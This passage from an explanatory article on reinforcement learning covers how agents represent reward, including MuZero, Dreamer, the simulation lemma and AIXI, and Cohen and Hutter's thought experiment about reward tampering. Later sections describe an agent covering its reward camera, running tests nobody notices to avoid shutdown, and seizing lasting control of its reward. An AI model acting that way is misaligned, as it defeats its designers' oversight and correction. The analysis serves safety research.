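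Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out how a network of the same design makes its plans. They found individual channels that represent a box or the agent moving in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 such channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The weights that connect the channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the move. Walls produce negative activations that spread back along a route and erase it. The connecting weights contain part of a transition model, since they capture where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible.

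Most of this is knowledge of the environment and a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. The probes tested for future moves, not future rewards. The activations still reflect reward, because routes start from the targets, where boxes earn points. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to Q-values, with targets contributing positive values and obstacles negative ones.

But the comparison fails for the penalty on each step. In training, the agent received +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing and −0.1 for every step. Correct Q-values would be lower for longer routes, but the activations are not. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The network has learned to act as though steps were penalized without representing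 the penalty in its plan. A separate output, which estimates the return for use in training, may well reflect the penalty, since the researchers suspect that it counts the squares in the planned route.

### An agent's forecasts of reward in Crafter

Evidence that agents learn about reward itself comes from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent achieves each of 22 goals, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gives 0.1 for each point of health gained and deducts 0.1 for each point lost. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a model-free agent on the game for billions of steps. They then edited single features of a situation and observed how its value network's forecasts changed.

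An agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 situations, the forecast was highest when both were present, so the network had learned more than an association between diamonds and reward. The forecast was also higher for a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than for an unripe one in 99.3% of cases. Forecasts fell as the agent's inventory filled up. The agent has no memory of what it has already achieved, but the items it carries are a good indication of how much reward is left. During training, the forecasts for a goal became more reliable as the agent got better at achieving it, as one would expect from Cohen and Hutter's claim.

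Although the researchers had not intended it, the agent also learned that it could avoid the penalties for starvation by walking into lava. It ended the game this way in 69% of 10,000 episodes. Starvation reduces the reward by 0.1 for every point of health lost, but death in lava does not reduce it. Just before these deaths, the forecast was negative 72% of the time, and food, water or energy was almost always close to running out. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava. It also collected more diamonds and ate more plants, each of which earns a reward of 1 under the original rules.

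This suggests that the first agent was missing out on reward by its own standard. Its value network estimated how much reward the agent would earn if it kept playing the same way, and that estimate can be accurate even when there is a better way to play that the agent doesn't know.

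## MuZero and Dreamer, which plan with a learned model of reward

The Crafter agent had to try another way of playing to find out how much reward it would get. An agent with a world model can predict the rewards of actions without taking them. DeepMind's MuZero does this before every move, and a family of agents called Dreamer does it during training.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules that programmers gave AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions, all of them neural networks:

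- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. In Atari games, its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

MuZero can follow a line of play that has never occurred by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. Suppose three actions have predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and lead to a hidden state with a value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the estimated return is 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5 ≈ 4.46.

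To train the functions, the algorithm takes a stretch of a past game, encodes the first position and feeds in the actions that the agent actually took. At the start and after each of the next five actions, it compares the predictions with what happened:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k = 0 to 5.

The target for the predicted reward is the reward the agent received. In board games, the target for the predicted value is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward from the next several moves plus an estimate of the value after them. The policy's target comes from the tree search described below. The loss also includes a small penalty on large weights.

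MuZero's hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy. The loss doesn't require it to resemble the environment's real state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

### How the search uses the predictions

Before each move, MuZero runs a number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation starts at the current position and goes through three stages:

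1. It follows the tree of lines already considered, choosing the action with the highest score at each hidden state.
2. When it reaches an action that the search has not tried there, it uses the dynamics function to predict the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function to estimate the policy and value from there.
3. It calculates the return for the whole line and averages it into the estimate for every action along the way.

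The score of an action a is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is its average return so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, P(a) is the probability that the learned policy gives it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. In this role the learned policy is called the prior.

Suppose three actions have had 30, 10 and 0 simulations. The first two have average returns of 0.6 and 0.5, and the untried one counts as 0. If the prior gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.28 and 0.02, their scores are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.16, and the search selects the first action again. With a prior of one third for each, the scores would be 0.69, 0.74 and 2.64, and the search would select the untried action. The prior therefore strongly influences which predictions the model computes during the search.

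The more simulations an action receives, the more likely MuZero is to take it. MuZero also trains its policy network to match each action's share of the simulations, so the network gradually learns to choose what the search would have chosen.

In results published in *Nature* in 2020, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which was model-free. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. To see what the model contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning. That version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

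### Dreamer, which practises inside its model

Dreamer's world model predicts rewards too, but it also learns to reconstruct what the agent observes. Dreamer uses the model to train its policy instead of searching before each move. The policy acts, the model predicts what follows, and the algorithm improves the policy using these imagined episodes. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as moving the computation for planning into training, since the finished policy can act without search.

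Imagined episodes have to stop somewhere, so a value network estimates the reward beyond that point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the target that the value network learns from:

Gₜ = r̂ₜ + γ ( (1 − λ) v(zₜ₊₁) + λ Gₜ₊₁ ),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, z is the model's internal state and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the target relies on the value network's estimate after a single imagined step. With λ = 1, it adds up predicted rewards to the end of the imagined episode. Every term is the output of a network, so errors in predicted reward go directly into what the policy learns.

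*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, introduced DreamerV3. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings or a specially arranged series of lessons, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The researchers also tested which training signals shaped the model's internal representation by blocking either those from reward and value or those from reconstructing the observations. DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstruction, whereas MuZero learns its representation entirely from predicting reward, value and policy.

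Dreamer 4 never plays the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, started with 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players exploring Minecraft. They first trained a network to predict the next frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained it to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. A task was rewarded when the recording's event log showed that the player had completed it. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, using the predicted rewards.

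Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games after being taught only to imitate the players. Practicing inside its learned model helped Dreamer 4 most with the hardest items and also made it faster.

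Later variants of Dreamer change how it generates imagined futures. Standard Dreamer follows one sampled future at a time from each starting point. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) modifies it to follow several in parallel, which raised its score by 4.5% in a simple game of tag. Horizon Imagination generates several future observations at once to make longer imagined episodes computationally practical.

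### How accurate a model has to be

How much can errors in a model distort its estimate of value? The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, answers this for a fixed policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose every predicted reward is within ε_R of the true average. Suppose also that for every state and action, the differences between the predicted and the true transition probabilities, summed over all possible next states, come to at most ε_T. Then, for any policy and any starting state,

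|true value − predicted value| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the predicted rewards are exactly right and ε_T is 0.01, the bound is 0.45 out of 10 (4.5%) when γ is 0.9, and 49.5 out of 100 (49.5%) when γ is 0.99.

Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma overstates the damage over long horizons. It adds up the errors from every step as though the model could go on misplacing new probability forever, even after it has misplaced all there is. Their own bound is

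1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

and no smaller one is possible. An agent that plans in the faulty model may also choose the wrong policy. Its loss compared with the best policy can be at most twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent chooses.

| With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
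| Error allowed by the original lemma | 4.5% | 49.5% |
| Error allowed by the tight bound | 4.3% | 33% |
| Limit on the loss from planning in the model | 8.6% | 66% |

In Lobel and Parr's worst case, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the agent stays there forever, but the model predicts a 0.5% chance at each step of dropping into a state that never gives any reward. This counts as a transition error of 0.01, because the model's probability is 0.005 too low for staying and 0.005 too high for dropping. At a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 67. Reducing the error in the value estimate to 4.3% would require a model eleven times as accurate about transitions.

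Errors in predicted reward are less serious than errors in predicted transitions. If every predicted reward is off by 0.01 and the transitions are right, the value is off by at most 1% of the maximum at either discount factor. A wrong transition matters more because every later prediction then starts from the wrong state, whereas a wrong reward affects only its own step. An agent that plans far ahead therefore needs to predict where its actions lead even more precisely than the reward at each step.

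The lemma assumes that the errors are small for every state and action, which is hard to check in practice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a second version that uses the model's average error on the data it learned from. It has an extra term, which grows as the policy under evaluation departs from the one that collected the data:

2√2 R √ε_π / (1 − γ)²,

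where R is the maximum reward and ε_π measures the difference between the two policies. This term remains even if the model is perfect on the data. Because errors compound in this way, Luo and colleagues note, some systems imagine fewer than ten steps at a time.

### Why good performance doesn't require an accurate model

The simulation lemma guarantees that an agent will do well if the model it plans with is accurate enough. Cohen and Hutter argue in the other direction, from good performance to accurate knowledge, and the lemma doesn't support that inference. An agent can do well with a model that is wrong about nearly everything, provided that the errors don't change the values it calculates.

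For example, suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and X has a value of 2 and Y a value of 4. A faulty model predicts that the action always leads to state Z, which has a value of 3. Its prediction is wrong every time, but the average of 2 and 4 is also 3, so the Bellman equation gives the same result with this model as with an accurate one.

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the same under both models for every policy and value function in those sets. An agent that uses only those policies and value functions gets the same results from either model, so it may as well use the simpler one.

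A model can pass this test even if its reward is wrong. One example is the corridor model in which moving right from B gave a reward of 0.9 and ended the episode. MuZero's training discourages this mistake by comparing each predicted reward with the one received.

The more policies and value functions the agent has to handle, the fewer faulty models survive. If Y's value rises from 4 to 10 in the example, the true average becomes 6 while the faulty model still gives 3. Grimm and colleagues proved that with enough sufficiently different policies and value functions, the only value-equivalent model left is the true one. The number needed is finite: if the rewards are known, it takes as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent value functions as there are states. (A separate theorem does derive a model from performance alone, but for agents that can achieve many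 different goals.)

They also proved that the model that best predicts transitions may be worse for planning than another model of the same size. A small network can't represent everything, and ordinary training uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect value. In their experiments, they collected data with a random policy and learned the rewards in the same way each time. They then trained one model to predict transitions and another to produce correct Bellman updates, and planned with each. The second model led to better policies in two small grid games and in balancing a pole on a cart, especially when the models were small.

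Grimm and colleagues treat MuZero as an application of their principle. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, strengthened the connection by showing that if a simplified version of MuZero's loss fell to zero, the model would give the correct long-run value for every policy in the set. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, so researchers have to measure how close MuZero's model comes to those values.

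### Testing MuZero's reward predictions

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, so a given sequence of actions from a given state always earned the same rewards. They fed such sequences into an agent's model, added up the discounted rewards it predicted and compared the total with the true one. This measures knowledge of reward in the second sense, forecasting.

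The first test used the agent's own policy. The model's predictions were almost exact one or a few steps ahead, but the error grew steadily with the number of steps, up to the longest stretch on which the agent had trained (five steps in Breakout and ten in the other two games). So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had supplied its data.

Next, they tried every possible sequence of a fixed length, which in the pole-balancing task meant all 256 ways of pushing the cart left or right eight times. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted reward. This was true in all three games and seemed to become more pronounced with training.

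Poor forecasts of senseless play may not matter, so He and colleagues took the model from one point in an agent's training and tested it on the policies the same agent had at other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In pole balancing and spacecraft landing, early models made large errors about later, better policies, which are the ones planning is meant to discover. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

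Each model was also less accurate about the agent's earlier policies than about its current one. As an agent improved, the situations in which it could predict reward well changed along with its play. The experiment can't show whether better agents had more accurate models overall, because He and colleagues tested each model on the situations its own agent encountered, and errors from different sets of situations aren't comparable.

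The last experiment tested planning. The researchers replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend more on the model, and ran the search with and without the learned prior. Without the prior, search in the learned model worked somewhat for pole balancing, but far less well than search with the true rules, and it failed completely in spacecraft landing and Breakout. With the prior, planning in the learned model improved on the policy network alone in pole balancing and spacecraft landing, though less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy network.

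The prior steered the search towards familiar actions. In pole balancing, He and colleagues found that the predicted rewards along the action sequences the search followed were more accurate with the prior than without it. MuZero can therefore perform well with a model that is unreliable for many action sequences, because the search rarely explores them.

These were small tasks, and the results may not carry over to Go, MuZero's strongest game. Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained Go agent search for up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training, and it still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. Their Atari results look more like those of He and colleagues. Performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go, and the agent played well even when it followed the policy network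 with no real search.

### Practising in a model that is wrong

If a policy learns inside a model that wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, training pushes the policy towards that place. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model exploitation. DreamerV3 can recover from it because the agent keeps playing the real game, and the new data correct the model. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings, so it gets no new data to correct its model.

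Hafner and colleagues took three precautions. They penalised the policy for moving away from its earlier imitation of the human players, which also kept it close to the play that the model had seen. They trained the model to predict the game using only ordinary stretches of the recordings, because extra clips selected to show a player completing a task would have made it too optimistic. They also blocked information about the agent's task from reaching the part of the network that predicts the next frame. Otherwise the model might have learned that people who set out to mine a diamond tend to get one, and predicted diamonds whatever the agent did.

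To test Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. One of the model's weaknesses was the player's inventory, where items were sometimes unclear or turned into other items. This could matter for reward, because most of the 20 rewarded tasks involve obtaining an item.

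The model could also apply what it had learned about the effects of actions to places it had only watched on video. Hafner and colleagues trained a version with the players' actions for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but only video for two other regions with different scenery and materials. In those regions, its predicted images still improved 76% to 80% as much as they would have with a full record of actions. When the researchers also left out the video of the other regions, the model generated poor images of one of them. These tests measured the quality of predicted images, which doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of reward.

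More recent systems respond by collecting new data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies inside a model that predicts both video and whether the robot succeeds. Each time the policy improves, the system updates the model with examples of the policy's new behaviour, because a fixed model fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches.

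In all of these systems, better performance goes with accurate reward forecasts mainly along the paths the agent takes or its data cover. Cohen and Hutter warn about an agent interfering with the way its reward arrives, a path it would not have taken before. The accuracy of MuZero's forecasts for its own play is weak evidence that it could correctly predict the reward for such interference.

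## The box and the camera, a thought experiment about the source of reward

MuZero trains a single model to predict reward. An agent could instead consider many rival explanations of where its reward comes from and see which ones its experience supports. Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent of this kind, AIXI, in 2000. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne used a thought experiment to work out what an ideal agent would come to believe about the source of its reward.

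### AIXI, which weighs every explanation

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts the reward function as part of the environment, so each program is a possible explanation of the agent's rewards as well as its observations. What happens next in an environment can depend on the whole history, so the environments don't have to be Markov decision processes.

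Before it has seen anything, AIXI gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, so every extra bit halves the weight. As the history h grows, AIXI multiplies this starting weight by ν(h), the probability that ν would have produced the observations and rewards in h in response to the agent's actions:

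weight of ν = 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(h)

The term 2^(−K(ν)) favours simple explanations, and ν(h) favours those that fit the evidence. Suppose one program treats each reward as a coin flip between 0 and 1, and another program, 10 bits longer, predicts every reward exactly. The shorter program starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Each reward halves this ratio, because the coin-flip program gave it a probability of ½. After 10 rewards the programs have equal weight, and after 20 the longer one has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter.

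AIXI then follows the policy with the highest value, averaged over all the environments:

AIXI's policy = the π that maximises Σ_ν w(ν | h) V(π, ν, h)

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of ν, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. V(π, ν, h) is the value of policy π after history h if ν is the true environment. The sum runs over every environment on the list. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the main idea as replacing the unknown true environment in the Bellman equation with this weighted mixture.

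AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. As Genewein and colleagues explain, an action that reduces uncertainty helps the agent earn more reward later, and the formula already includes that benefit. Once AIXI is sure enough about its environment, it stops exploring.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K(ν) for every environment. Hutter designed a limited version to outdo any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and computes for at most time t. This version takes about t × 2^l time to compute, which doubles with every extra bit. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) instead replaces the full list of environments with a mixture that a computer can handle efficiently.

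### What AIXI learns about reward

Let μ be the true environment, and let ξ(h) be the probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the history h. Since μ is on AIXI's list, ξ(h) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(h). Taking logarithms gives

log₂ μ(h) − log₂ ξ(h) ≤ K(μ).

The left-hand side measures how much worse AIXI's predictions have been than those of someone who knew the true environment. AIXI loses one bit each time it gives an event half its true probability. If the shortest program for the true environment is 1,000 bits long, AIXI can lose at most 1,000 bits in total, however long it runs. Its average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* uses a bound of this type to show that a mixture's predictions quickly approach the true probabilities.

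The agent's long-run forecasts of reward become accurate too. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that while AIXI follows its own policy, the value it expects from that policy converges to the true value with probability 1. But according to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), when an agent has this kind of prior, its confidence that no future reward will ever be negative may grow more slowly than any computable function, though it typically becomes confident about the near future much earlier.

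These results cover only what AIXI experiences. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why they do not extend to actions it never takes. Like a greedy learner in a bandit problem, AIXI may never try a better policy that it undervalues. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture that AIXI would end up acting optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) traces AIXI's failure to the starting weights, which can be so bad that it never learns to act optimally.

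Leike and Hutter show how bad the starting weights can be. They take any computable policy and add to AIXI's mixture an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Suppose the added environment has ten times the weight of the original mixture and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expected reward for departing from the policy is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per step on average. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 per step from doing so. While it does, the added environment and the original mixture make identical predictions, so the ten-to-one ratio never changes.

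In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half right. AIXI's forecast for that policy would still become accurate.

Leike and Hutter call this prior unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors in pure prediction, but there is no such guarantee for an agent that chooses what to observe. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed almost anywhere, because the theory can't use simplifying assumptions like the Markov property.

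This matters for Cohen and Hutter's claim because AIXI is supposed to be the most capable agent possible. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. But Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built with one programming language can score close to the minimum when the test uses another.

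More exploration would help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling. But Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

AIXI may also fail to identify the true explanation of events it has experienced. If two programs have assigned the same probability to everything so far, the evidence cannot distinguish between them, and the ratio of their weights does not change.

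### The magic box

Cohen's thought experiment concerns two explanations of this kind. In it, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says the box is meant to set aside a different problem, that people cannot measure how good the world is. The number on the box is always right, so what follows cannot be the result of a badly chosen measure.

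The agent could conclude that the reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the "distal" and "proximal" models, because the box is further from the agent's computations than the camera. Both fit every reward the agent has received, just as both explanations of the can-collecting robot's reward did.

The agent can use a piece of paper to test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent puts a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent would receive 0.4 if reward followed the box, but it receives 1, so reward follows the camera.

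To see how the agent's beliefs would change, suppose it starts out thinking the box explanation nine times as likely as the camera explanation. Allowing for the odd misreading, the box explanation gives a reward of 1 in this test a probability of 0.01, and the camera explanation gives it 0.99. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the result gives

box: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

camera: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

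The probability of the camera explanation is now 0.099/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 92%.

| What the agent has observed | Box explanation | Camera explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 10% |
| A million rewards with a clear view of the box | 90% | 10% |
| One test with the paper | 8% | 92% |
| Two tests with the paper | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Even a million ordinary rewards would not help the agent tell which explanation is right, but a single test would nearly settle the question. Cohen says that if nothing ever comes between the box and the camera, both explanations should count as equally correct.

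The reward might instead depend on the signal in the wire behind the camera, or on the output of the program that reads the image. The paper test cannot separate these explanations from the camera explanation, because the paper changes the camera's view, the signal and the output together, but a test further along the chain could. The agent can always change the signal somewhere between a distant event and the reward, and so discover that the event does not control the reward. But it learns about its reward only from the signal that finally arrives, so it can never observe that signal giving the wrong reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that an agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

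### The argument from capability

The thought experiment assumes that the agent thinks of the camera explanation in the first place. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would, and the argument has three premises:

1. To act skilfully in an unknown environment, an agent has to form hypotheses about it at least as well as a person.
2. The process that produces the agent's reward is part of that environment.
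3. People can think of the camera explanation.

It follows that a sufficiently advanced agent will think of it too.

Cohen supports the claim about skilful action with the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. To do better than a human therapist, the agent would probably have to be at least as good at guessing what was causing the depression and what might relieve it. Cohen also gives the example of unfamiliar video games, in which a player has to find out what earns points. The premise does not apply to programs like AlphaZero that already have the rules, but nobody can write down the rules of the real world. Cohen accepts that for many narrow tasks, training could produce a good policy that never reasons about what it should be doing.

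Reward belongs to the environment almost by definition, since the environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Cohen adds a practical reason, which is that any information a designer sends the agent, such as economic statistics, has to travel through a physical system, such as a cable, that the agent might affect. If the designer instead told the agent to make the world better, the program would need some way to use that sentence to choose actions, and Cohen has seen no convincing proposal for one.

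As for whether people can think of the camera explanation, Cohen and colleagues did.

But the argument has a gap. An agent could be better than people at forming hypotheses in general and still miss one that a person would think of, just as a better doctor can miss a diagnosis that a worse one makes. The conclusion follows only if "at least as well" means that the agent thinks of everything a person would, a much stronger premise that the therapist example does little to support. The example does support the weaker conclusion that an agent good at finding out how the world works will probably also find out how its reward works, unless something keeps it from considering the question. AIXI doesn't need the argument, because its hypotheses include every computable explanation from the start.

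Considering an explanation is also a long way from believing it. To get from one to the other, and then to the warning about advanced AI, Cohen and colleagues need five more assumptions:

- The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what it could gain from more information.
- It does not start with an overwhelming preference for the box explanation.
- It can test the two explanations cheaply.
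- With a wide enough range of possible actions, it can probably find a way to gain lasting control of its reward.
- It would beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest for that control.

The assumptions about the agent's starting preference and the cost of testing decide whether it ever learns what sets its reward.

### An agent that has only ever seen chess

Cohen does not expect every capable agent to take the camera explanation seriously. For an agent that has only ever seen a chessboard and gets a reward for winning, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a short explanation. The alternative explanation has to include a planet, a computer on that planet that simulates chess games, and a part of the computer that records who won. Cohen thinks this is so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time on it.

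AIXI's weights show how large such a difference can be. If the longer explanation needs 100 extra bits, the shorter one starts with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times its weight. In the paper's example, each test multiplied the odds of the camera explanation over its rival by 99. At that rate, the agent would need 16 tests before the longer explanation became more likely. This agent would struggle to run even one test, because it can only move chess pieces.

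Cohen replies that an agent working in the wider world may already have to understand computers and cameras to do its job. If so, the camera explanation takes only a few more bits to describe. A starting ratio of nine to one corresponds to a difference of about three bits.

According to this reply, an agent's knowledge of its reward depends on the breadth of its tasks as well as its skill. A superhuman chess agent may never consider that its reward comes from a computer, while a mediocre household robot might.

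Designers could also try to create a strong preference. One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera with paper several times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent would have to receive this message somehow, perhaps through a button that the designer presses. All the data would then fit a new explanation, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Because this explanation is longer than the old one, enough such complications might make the agent ignore it. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

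Leike and Hutter's work suggests another way that a preference could keep an agent from learning what produces its reward. Their dogmatic prior stops an agent from experimenting because the agent expects terrible results from anything new. They proved their result for Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general. An agent could give the camera explanation a probability of 10% and still never cover the camera, if it were convinced that doing so would end its rewards forever. It would then never see the evidence that could change its mind. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent has no "strong innate convictions" about such details. Whether a trained agent has them depends on its design and training, not only on its capability.

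### What a test costs

Suppose an agent normally receives a reward of 0.6 at each step and loses a total of 0.6 by arranging the paper test. If the camera explanation is right, the agent could then receive 1 at every step by leaving the paper in place, provided that nobody removed it. If the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 10%, the test adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the expected reward for each remaining step. The expected gain exceeds the loss if the agent cares about more than 15 further steps. If the probability were one in a billion, the agent would have to care about more than 1.5 billion further steps.

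An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would therefore not run the test even at 10%, so Cohen proposes short-sighted, or myopic, agents as one way to avoid the problem. Such an agent can still use everything it has learned, because only the period over which it adds up its rewards has to be short.

Cohen expects that a far-sighted agent would have to give up little reward to experiment, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find a way to do so. This seems plausible from the paper alone. But Cohen also says in the interview that people would switch off an agent they caught manipulating its camera, and an agent that planned far ahead would have to take this into account. Being switched off would deprive it of all its future rewards, so the more it cared about the future, the more it would have to lose from an obvious test. It would need an experiment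 that nobody noticed or that looked like an accident. Someone else might also block the camera by chance, giving the agent the evidence without an experiment of its own.

The agent must also be willing to take the risk, and Cohen has designed agents that are not. The latest version, by Ebtekar and Cohen, considers it possible that rewards could be as low as some large negative number −L, although actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If it expects 0.9 and could get at most 1, it can gain only 0.1, and with L = 1,000, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of the worst reward cancels that gain. When the value the agent expects falls below a set threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent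 can learn from them.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that its own planning won't trigger an unprecedented event before a mentor does, as long as a short enough program could recognise the event. Such an agent could suspect that its reward follows the camera and never check. It would still perform about as well as its mentors, or better, but its knowledge of the source of its reward would stay incomplete. Because the guarantee compares the agent only with its mentors, the proof doesn't show whether an agent could far outperform people while avoiding everything they had not tried.

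### From an ideal agent to a trained one

AIXI considers the camera explanation because Hutter defined it to consider every computable explanation. Engineers train neural networks instead, and a network may contain nothing like a list of explanations.

There is some reason to think the ideal agent is still informative. Ebtekar and Cohen regard AIXI as an idealisation of the preference for simple patterns that researchers have found in large neural networks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge model to predict internet text approximates AIXI's method of prediction, within the limits of computing power. But AIXI also plans, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far reinforcement learning teaches such models to make decisions implicitly. They add that current models are clearly weak at robust planning and at learning continually from new experience. An agent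 would need both abilities to test explanations of its reward.

Another difference is that AIXI observes its rewards, while many trained policies never do. The rewards are part of AIXI's history, and it could not draw any conclusion from the paper test without them. If a paper with a high number on it covered the camera while one of these other policies was being trained, the learning algorithm would make whatever the policy had just done more probable. The policy could learn to cover the camera this way without having any explanation of why doing so produced reward.

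Cohen replies that an agent which has to learn new tasks after training needs some observation from which to judge how well it is doing, such as the score in a game or a user saying "perfect, that's great". The agent can then interfere with that observation, for example by controlling what its microphone picks up. The danger remains, but the agent has to know something different. A chatbot that tries to hear praise may know exactly how to get it without knowing anything about the reward its developers used in training.

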